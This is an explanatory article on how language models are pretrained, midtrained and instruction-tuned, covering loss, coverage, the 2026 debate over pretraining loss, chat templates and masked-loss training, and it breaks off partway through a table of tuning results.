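# Pretraining and Instruction Tuning: How Language Models Learn Language in General and Then Adapt to Tasks

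## Why language models are trained in two stages

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build nearly all such models in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text from web pages, books and computer code. During adaptation, also called post-training, developers train it further on far less data so that it answers questions, follows instructions and performs particular jobs. Assistants such as ChatGPT go through both stages. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes, and much of their evidence concerns how well a model does on tasks it was not trained to do.

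### Basic terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to text. Given the tokens so far, it gives a probability for each token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the network. Modern models have billions to trillions of weights, and training adjusts them. At each training step, the software compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the correct token got a low probability. It then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

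Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then added, as a web page might, that the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush and that John McCain was a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an adapted version of the same model, treated the fragment as a question. It replied that George W. Bush was president in 2006, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

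Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs. A person, a second model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Transfer means better performance on one task because of training on another. Two terms for prompts came into wide use after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined them in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as to translate a word into French. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples before the case to solve. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. Neither term specifies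 how the model was trained. Researchers give zero-shot prompts to both base models and instruction-tuned models, and the results mean different things.

### The shortage of labelled examples

Until about 2018, researchers usually trained a program for a language task on labelled examples of that task. For textual entailment, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, people had to label thousands of sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Those labels were of little direct use for summarising an article or sorting film reviews, so each new task needed a new dataset. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They started from the observation that labelled data for particular tasks was scarce, while unlabelled text was abundant.

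Unlabelled text is far more plentiful than labelled examples. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested their model on eleven tasks. Eight came from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, and had between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples each. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was producing about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019). Most of that text was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, but heavy filtering of the April 2019 crawl still left about 750 gigabytes of reasonably clean English.

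Raw text also comes with its own labels. When a model learns to predict the next word, the correct answer is the word that follows in the text, so every position in every document becomes a training example without an annotator.

It is less obvious why learning to predict words should help a model judge entailment or the sentiment of film reviews. Raffel and colleagues point out that language tasks require knowledge ranging from how words are spelled to facts such as that a tuba will not fit in most backpacks, and all of it can make some next word easier to predict. Radford and colleagues offered a stronger hypothesis, that a model learns to perform many of the tasks themselves because doing so improves its predictions. They found some evidence for this by appending the word "very" to sentences from film reviews and checking whether their model, without any fine-tuning, gave "positive" or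 "negative" the higher probability as the next word. OpenAI reported that this method was about 80% accurate, on a par with classic baselines for the dataset.

Training in two stages also puts most of the computation in a stage that doesn't have to be repeated for each task. OpenAI pretrained the first GPT once, which took a month on eight graphics processors, and then released the model. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone starting from their own pretrained model could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's chips for machine learning.

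### From ULMFiT to ChatGPT

For years before these models, researchers had used unlabelled text to compute word vectors, lists of numbers that place related words near each other, and fed them into systems otherwise trained from scratch. Pretraining a whole network and then fine-tuning it was already common in image recognition. Attempts to do the same with language had mostly disappointed because the models overfitted small datasets and lost what they had learned from general text.

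Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that fine-tuning language models was a sound idea held back by poor training technique. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrained a language model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles (103 million words), continued the same kind of training on text from the target task, and only then trained a classifier on labelled examples. To preserve what the model had already learned, they used different learning rates for different layers and unfroze the layers one at a time. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When Howard and Ruder also trained it on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled examples. The paper's abstract gives only the hundredfold figure and doesn't mention that it depended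 on the unlabelled reviews.

GPT-1 followed in June 2018. Radford and colleagues pretrained a Transformer, a network design from 2017 that handles long passages well, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each task, they then added one small output layer and fine-tuned the whole network, usually for just three passes through the labelled data. GPT-1 beat the best earlier systems, many of them designed specifically for the task, on 9 of 12 datasets. The best score on RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, rose from 53.3% to 59.0%. On the Story Cloze Test, which involves choosing the right ending to a short story, it rose from 77.6% to 86.5%.

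Those gains could have come from the new network design. To check, Radford and colleagues trained the same Transformer on the labelled data alone. Its average score over eight tasks was 59.9, against 74.7 with pretraining. An older design, a single-layer LSTM, scored 69.1 with pretraining, so on this evidence pretraining mattered a good deal more than the Transformer did. The average is crude because it mixes accuracies with correlations, and the effect varied widely between tasks. Without pretraining, the score for rating how similar two sentences are fell from 82.0 to 30.9, while the score for sentiment classification fell only from 91.3 to 84.0. Pretraining also did not guarantee good results on small datasets. On RTE, an entailment dataset with 2,490 examples, GPT-1 scored 56.0%, barely above the 53.8% it scored without pretraining and below the 61.7% of an earlier system trained on several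 tasks together.

BERT, which Devlin and colleagues at Google published that October, was trained to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 predicted each token from the ones before it. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words and scored 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. As with GPT-1, each task used its own fine-tuned copy of the same pretrained weights.

Each copy of the model also needed its own output layer, because one task required a category and another a span of text. In 2019, Raffel and colleagues removed this difference with T5, a model that took text as input and produced text as output for every task. For a translation, the user put "translate English to German:" before the sentence. To indicate entailment, the model wrote the word "entailment". One training objective could then serve every task in both stages. T5 still needed labelled examples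 to learn what each prefix meant.

By 2019, OpenAI was trying to do without labelled examples for each task. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights pretrained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and reported rudimentary translation, summarisation and question answering from prompts alone. Its explanation was that sufficiently varied text already contains demonstrations of many tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper, argued that collecting ever more labelled datasets and training on all of them would be very hard to scale, because each skill required hundreds to thousands of examples. However, GPT-2 performed far below specialised systems, and Brown and colleagues later noted that it had answered only 4% of the questions in one standard set.

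GPT-3 used the same approach in 2020 with 175 billion weights, and with few-shot prompts it sometimes equalled fine-tuned systems. Brown and colleagues objected to fine-tuning because labels are costly and because a large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, so that its benchmark score overstates how well it does the task in general.

A base model is awkward to use, though. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, observed that GPT-3 did much worse when given only an instruction than when given worked examples, possibly because instructions alone look unlike most pretraining text. To address this, they used instruction tuning, in which they rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and fine-tuned one model, FLAN, on the mixture. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*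 (2021) described a similar model, T0, a month later. Both projects returned to fine-tuning, but now a single tuned model was meant to handle many tasks, including new ones.

FLAN and T0 learned from academic datasets. To make InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers. They first used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers, then reinforcement learning from human rankings. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows the kind of failure they wanted to remove. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, InstructGPT gave an explanation, but GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Those requests are a reasonable guess at the rest of a page of such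 exercises.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and, according to Lambert, hinted that it had used the InstructGPT recipe. OpenAI said this recipe used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The second stage has grown since then. Lambert counts roughly 10,000 instruction examples for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024, and developers have also put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so the small size of the second stage is a weaker argument for OpenAI's view than it was in 2022.

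### Three meanings of "transfer without retraining"

When people say that a language model transfers to new tasks without retraining, they may be describing any of three situations. Each situation requires different experiments, and good results in one do not show that the model will do well in the others.

A tuned model may do a task that was absent from its tuning data, in which case developers have changed its weights, but not for that task. Researchers test this ability on held-out tasks, and the strength of the evidence depends on how strictly they keep those tasks out of the tuning data. A good result on one held-out entailment dataset proves little if the model was tuned on four others. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every dataset of a given type from the tuning data before testing the model on that type.

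A base model may do a task from the prompt alone, with its weights frozen, as was claimed for GPT-2 and GPT-3. There is no tuning data to inspect, so the concern is that the test questions may have appeared in the web text used for pretraining. Brown and colleagues checked for this overlap and judged that it made little difference on most datasets, though it may have inflated the scores on a few. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its pretraining. They also thought "zero-shot transfer", a name some authors had used for the method, was ambiguous because the prompt often contains examples.

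Or someone may move a finished adaptation to another model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tests the simplest way of doing this, which is arithmetic on the weights. Subtract the weights of an old base model from those of its tuned version, and add the difference to a new base model:

$$W_{\text{new, adapted}} = W_{\text{new, base}} + (W_{\text{old, tuned}} - W_{\text{old, base}})$$

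The new model is not itself trained on the instructions, yet it often performed about as well as a version fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The method depends on changes to particular weights carrying over to a different network, and a model's skill at unfamiliar tasks does not indicate whether they will. The experiments used successive versions of open-weight models, and the method worked best when the two models were linearly connected, which means roughly that one can blend their weights in any proportion and still get a working model.

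## What a model learns in pretraining and midtraining

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and the software corrects the weights. Pretraining consists only of this operation, repeated on different text until the developers stop it.

### One training step

Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The software splits it into tokens and feeds them to the network. At every position, the network computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

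$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that, after "The capital of France is", a half-trained model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 and spreads the other 0.75 over "a", "the", "located", "Lyon" and everything else. The loss at this position is the negative natural logarithm of the true token's probability, so it is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss is the average over all positions:

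$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A true token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, and one it gave 0.0001 adds 9.2. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this average is also called the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss. If every true token gets a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the perplexity to 1.11.

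The software then works out how to change the weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p_i - 1$ for the true token and $p_i$ for every other token. In the example, that is −0.75 for "Paris" and, if "located" had a probability of 0.1, +0.1 for "located". Raising the score of "Paris" would therefore lower the loss, and raising the score of "located" would increase it. An algorithm called backpropagation carries these numbers back through the network and computes, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a small change in it. The software moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, the update is

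$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and $\eta$, the learning rate, for the size of the step.

The probability of "Paris" rises from 0.25 to 0.9 over many steps, as the fact appears in one document after another. One step does not raise it that far because the same weights are also used to predict every other sentence, and each step uses the average loss over a batch that often runs to millions of tokens.

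### What prediction rewards

Capturing any regularity that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, so training favours weights that do this. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. After "17 × 24 =", the correct continuation is 408. A model can memorise short products like this one, but there are far too many long ones to memorise, so learning a general procedure for multiplying lowers the loss further. In a computer program, the arguments of a function call have to match the function's definition, which may be hundreds of lines earlier.

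Text also depends on who wrote it. An angry customer and a contract lawyer would continue "I must insist that" differently, so a model that infers the kind of writer from the first paragraph will predict the rest better. The model has to predict writers' errors as well as their knowledge. In records of games between weak chess players, the best prediction of the next move is often a blunder. A base model therefore learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and some researchers trace the character of AI assistants to this repertoire.

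Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most modern AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. The two are equivalent because, in information theory, a good code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the predictor gives probability $p$. "Paris" therefore takes 2 bits at a probability of 0.25 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. A predictor that has learned no geography needs more bits to store a geography book than one that has.

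However, the pressure to learn is very uneven. Every token counts equally in the average loss, and most tokens are articles, commas and the ends of familiar phrases. If the fact about Paris helps with one token in a million, raising that token's probability from 0.25 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by about 0.0000013. A rare skill can therefore have little effect on the loss even if it matters a great deal to users.

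### Why lower loss should help with other tasks

These examples make it plausible that prediction teaches useful things, but they don't show how much a drop in loss should improve performance on another task. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a result of this kind for text classification. They started from the hypothesis that many classification tasks can be rewritten as sentence completions, as in Radford and colleagues' test of film reviews with the word "very".

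Suppose that a simple linear rule, which takes a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities, separates the classes well, and that a model's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Saunshi and colleagues showed that a linear rule applied to the model's own features then solves the task with an additional error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Under this guarantee, halving the additional error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. The first assumption restricts the theorem to tasks whose answer already shows in the next word, so it suits sentiment classification but not writing a working program or a long proof.

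In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what a base model must provide, at the level of whole responses, for later training to succeed. Methods that sample answers and keep or reinforce the good ones only work if some of the samples are good. If the model produces a good answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good answer in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A hundred attempts produce at least one good answer 63% of the time when $p$ is 1%, but only 0.01% of the time when $p$ is one in a million, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce.

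Coverage describes whether the model gives good responses enough probability. Let $\pi$ be a source of good responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\hat\pi$ the model. For a chosen factor $N$, Chen and colleagues measured how often the model's probability for a good response is at least $N$ times too small:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

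A low value means good coverage. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best. They also proved that next-token training improves coverage as a by-product, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss does.

Coverage and loss can rank two models differently. For example, two models might face ten problems with one correct answer each. Model A gives every correct answer a probability of 0.1, so its average loss per answer is 2.30. Model B gives nine of the correct answers a probability of 0.5 and the tenth a probability of one in ten million, so its average loss is 2.24. B has the lower loss, but with fifty attempts per problem, A has a better than 99% chance of solving any given problem, while B will practically never solve the tenth. On this account, a base model's average loss is a rough guide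 to what developers can make of it, and the probability it assigns to good answers to hard problems is a better one.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Companies seldom publish the loss of their best models. In November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use such measurements to set shared limits on AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The geometric mean probability of the true token had been growing by about 2% a year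 and was now growing by about 17% a year.

METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised the possibility that the figures do not correct for a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Average loss per token is hard to compare across different tokenizers. He also noted that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubted this.

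If the curve is right, OpenAI's pretraining may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model known as Spud that appeared around March 2026. Anthropic's own loss curve, published in December, is at least consistent with this. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test text, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

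Mowshowitz points out that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. Because the models improved greatly over that time, he concludes that nearly all of the progress came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point with individual models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He compared models using Anthropic's overall capability score, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same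 loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's loss was roughly equal to GPT-4o's, and attributes much of the 22-point difference between their scores to reinforcement learning.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more systematic test. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured each one's base model's loss on text newer than its training data. He then used that loss and the release date to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points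 a year, which was 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained. So in this sample, about half of the yearly progress came from something other than better text prediction. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly addresses the complaint that OpenAI's code-only test favours recent models. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

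Techkoll also reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that gains in this ability can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes.

A high loss does not prove that a model is weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that appear there, yet it could be extremely capable. The example is contrived, but it shows how much loss can depend on tokens that may be irrelevant to the task.

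### Facts a model has memorised but cannot retrieve

Loss also does not always show whether a model has learned a fact in a usable form or only memorised a sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) separated the two in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and pretrained models from scratch on their biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half. The pretraining data included biographies of the second half, but the models were not fine-tuned on any questions about them.

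When the pretraining data contained one biography of each person, with the facts always in the same order, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. But after fine-tuning, they could answer at most about a tenth of the questions about the second half, and changing the fine-tuning settings did not help. When the pretraining data instead contained five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences in varying order, models given the same facts and the same fine-tuning answered more than nine in ten correctly.

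To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal activity. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe could identify the person's employer as soon as the model had processed the name. When models had been trained on only one fixed biography per person, the probe could do this only after the model had also processed the preceding sentences. Those models had in effect learned that this name, followed by this birth date, this city and this university, leads to that employer. That was enough to predict the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the name.

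Paraphrasing some facts can help a model recall others that it sees in only one wording. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li gave one group of people, the "celebrities", many varied biographies, and everyone else only one. Accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from under 10% to over 80%, although their own biographies had not changed. Apparently the models learned to attach facts to names from the celebrities' biographies, and then stored other people's facts in the same way.

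These experiments used small models and artificial facts, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs in a commercial model trained on the web, where famous facts appear in thousands of forms. But they do show that if pretraining has stored a fact in an unusable form, adapting the model to answer questions will not make the fact usable. Allen-Zhu and Li found another remedy besides paraphrasing, which was to mix questions about half the people into pretraining itself. The models could then answer most questions about the other half, and the researchers recommended that developers add instruction data before pretraining ends.

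### Midtraining

Developers now routinely add a shorter stage, midtraining, between general pretraining and post-training. The model still predicts the next token, but part of the text is more specialised: code, mathematics, or instructions with answers. Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with the training data in November 2025, gives an idea of the proportions.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Tokens |
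|---|---|
| Pretraining, mostly web pages, scientific documents and code | about 5.9 trillion |
| Midtraining, including mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning | 100 billion |
| Extension to long documents | 50 billion (7-billion-weight model) or 100 billion (32-billion-weight model) |

Midtraining is thus less than 2% as long as pretraining, but it still uses about thirty times as much text as the 3.3 billion words on which Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT.

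Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tested why such a stage helps. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens of C4, the filtered web text that Raffel and colleagues had made for T5. Partway through, they replaced between 5% and 20% of the web text with one of five mixes: code, mathematics, instructions from the FLAN collection, general knowledge questions, or higher-quality web pages. A control model continued on C4 alone for the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on four datasets and measured its loss on held-out examples from each. The results for three of the mixes at 1 billion weights, given as changes from the control (negative is better), were:

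| Fine-tuning data | Loss of control | Code mix (20%) | Mathematics mix (12%) | Instruction mix (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.174 | −0.286 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.942 | −0.015 | −0.091 | 0.000 |
| General instructions (LIMA) | 3.316 | −0.001 | −0.006 | −0.001 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.858 | +0.015 | +0.018 | −0.002 |

Code helped with code and mathematics with mathematics. Almost nothing else mattered, including the instruction mix, and for science questions the code and mathematics mixes did slight harm. Liu and colleagues explain the pattern as a bridge: midtraining helps most when the later tuning data are far from ordinary web text and the midtraining data lie between the two. To measure this, they compared how often each token occurs in the different datasets and defined the proximity advantage of a mix $M$ for a tuning dataset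 $T$ as

$$\mathrm{PA}(M \to T) = \mathrm{prox}(M, T) - \mathrm{prox}(\mathrm{C4}, T)$$

which is positive when the mix resembles the tuning data more than C4 does. Across all pairs of mix and tuning dataset, this advantage correlated strongly with the improvement in the smallest models ($r = 0.869$ at 70 million weights) and less strongly in larger ones. Judging by the table, code and mathematics probably account for most of the correlation, since the other pairs show hardly any improvement to explain.

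A mix can score well on this measure simply by resembling the tuning data, so the measure cannot show that an intermediate mix is better than the specialised data alone. To test that, Liu and colleagues compared midtraining with continued pretraining, in which the model switches entirely to specialised text. Midtraining gave a lower loss on both code and mathematics, and left the models better at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning. However, the code runs differed in timing as well as in data. The code mix began after 12.6 billion tokens, while the switch to pure code came after 83 billion. By these figures, the model that switched was trained on about twice as much code and still did worse, but it is hard to separate the effect of the later start from that of the missing web text. Timing clearly matters, since in further experiments models coped with a high proportion of code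 if it was introduced early but needed a lower proportion if it was introduced late.

A short derivation suggests why a bridge might also protect what the model already knows. Let $J_P$ be the loss on pretraining text, $J_T$ the loss on the tuning data, and $\theta_0$ the weights when tuning starts. After $K$ tuning steps with learning rate $\eta$, under standard assumptions about how smooth the losses are,

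$$J_P(\theta_K) - J_P(\theta_0) \leq -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k) \rangle + L_P\,\eta\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{\star}\bigr)$$

The left side is the amount of forgetting. When the two losses pull the weights in opposite directions, the sum on the right is negative, so the minus sign in front of it makes the first term positive, which allows more forgetting. The last term grows with the gap tuning has to close between the starting loss $J_T(\theta_0)$ and the lowest attainable loss $J_T^{\star}$, and with a constant $L_P$ that limits how sharply the pretraining loss can curve. Midtraining on related data narrows this gap by lowering $J_T(\theta_0)$. The right side is only an upper limit on forgetting, and in the experiments midtraining did not help in every case. The mathematics mix cut the loss on web text after tuning on school mathematics from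 3.134 to 3.018, while the code mix raised it to 3.158.

The term "midtraining" covers quite different schedules. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the code mix was introduced after a tenth of training and kept until the end, so it was present for most of what would ordinarily be called pretraining. In Olmo 3, midtraining is a brief stage near the end. The training objective doesn't mark a clear boundary either, since pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning all minimise the same loss on example text. They differ in the choice and amount of text and in the learning rate.

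Including instruction data in midtraining complicates any comparison between a base model and its tuned version. GPT-3 was close to a model of ordinary text, so InstructGPT's new behaviour could reasonably be attributed to adaptation. The base version of Olmo 3 has already trained on instructions, answers and worked reasoning. If it follows an instruction without further tuning, it may not have learned to do so from general web text. If instruction tuning then changes it only slightly, one reason may be that some of the tuning took place before the base model was finished.

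## How instruction tuning works

In instruction tuning, developers label the speakers in pairs of requests and responses, then train the base model to predict the responses. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that a model trained on text in which answers follow questions will learn to complete a question with an answer.

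### The chat template

A model trained on pairs of questions and answers still needs a sign that the input is a request and that a reply comes next. In Patel's example, a text predictor should continue the phrase "alligator and crocodile", but someone who types it into a chatbot probably wants to know how the two animals differ. Labels such as "User:" and "Model:" would mostly work, but they also occur in ordinary text, for instance when somebody asks what the label "User:" is for. Developers therefore add special tokens to the vocabulary, and the tokenizer keeps them distinct from anything a user types.

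The chat template is the rule for arranging these tokens. It usually has markers that open the system message (standing instructions from the developer), the user's turn and the assistant's turn, and a marker that closes each one. In longer conversations, the user and assistant turns alternate. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course on post-training, notes that model families use different tokens for the same structure, and that a small mismatch between template and tokenizer can break training.

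The finished model needs the same template. The sample code on the model card for *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), wraps the user's message in the template and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The most likely continuation is then a reply.

Olmo 3's midtraining data included instructions, but with little of this special formatting. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain prompts worked much better than the usual post-training templates when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. So a base model that has seen many instructions still has to learn the template.

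### The masked loss

Pretraining counts every token in the loss. Instruction tuning normally counts only the tokens of the response, which practitioners call masking the prompt. If $m_t$ is 1 for a response token and 0 for any other token, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Setting every $m_t$ to 1 gives back the pretraining loss. Suppose a training example consists of the question "Capital of Kenya?" and the answer "Nairobi." Early in tuning, the model might assign these invented probabilities:

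| Token | Probability | Counted? | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker that opens the user's turn | – | no | – |
| Capital | 0.001 | no | – |
| of | 0.7 | no | – |
| Kenya | 0.01 | no | – |
| ? | 0.3 | no | – |
| marker that closes the turn | – | no | – |
| marker that opens the assistant's turn | – | no | – |
| Nair | 0.5 | yes | 0.69 |
| obi | 0.99 | yes | 0.01 |
| . | 0.6 | yes | 0.51 |
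| marker that closes the turn | 0.1 | yes | 2.30 |

The loss is 0.88, the average of the four counted values. Most of it comes from the closing marker, because this model assigns a fairly high probability to the correct capital but hasn't yet learned to stop after giving it.

If the four tokens of the question also counted, they would add 13.07 to the sum, almost four times as much as the whole answer. Questions are hard to predict, and an assistant doesn't need to predict them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that prompts are masked because counting them wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise them. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), a paper on two Arabic-centred models, adds that masking avoids penalising short responses.

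The model still reads the masked tokens. "Nairobi" is a good prediction only because "Kenya" came earlier, so training also adjusts how the network processes the question, to the extent that this helps predict the answer. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, long responses dominate it. A 1,000-token essay has 250 times the weight of this four-token answer.

### Where the examples come from

Academic datasets rewritten as instructions, like those behind FLAN and T0, are plentiful and already have reference answers. But the answers are often just a label or a short phrase, so they tend to teach terse, exact responses.

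Human-written answers can show what a helpful reply to an open-ended request looks like, but they are slow and expensive to produce, and Patel points out that little existing text takes the form of questions and answers. Datasets of these answers can be small, though. LIMA, a carefully selected dataset from 2023, has only 1,000 examples.

Most developers now rely heavily on answers that other models generate. The Alpaca dataset, an early example, had about 52,000 instructions with answers from one of OpenAI's models. Developers can also sample several answers to each prompt and keep the best, a method called rejection sampling. Choosing a good answer is easier for a person than writing one, and software can check many answers in mathematics and programming.

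A model trained this way picks up both good and bad patterns from its teacher's responses. When Ettinger and colleagues prepared generated data for Olmo 3, they removed mentions of other models' identities and training dates, responses with too many Chinese characters, and responses that used the same sentences repeatedly. They remarked that it takes considerable work to make a model identify itself correctly after training on so much text from other models.

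The subject of the examples matters too. To choose a mixture for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tuned an older model, OLMo 2, on a base mix of 100,000 examples, then repeated the tuning with one further source added. Some of the scores were:

| Tuning data | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Varied reasoning (BBH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
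| Base mix | 61.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| + FLAN | 60.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| + WildChat (real users' prompts) | 59.7 | 19.2 | 6.9 | 30.7 | 23.2 |
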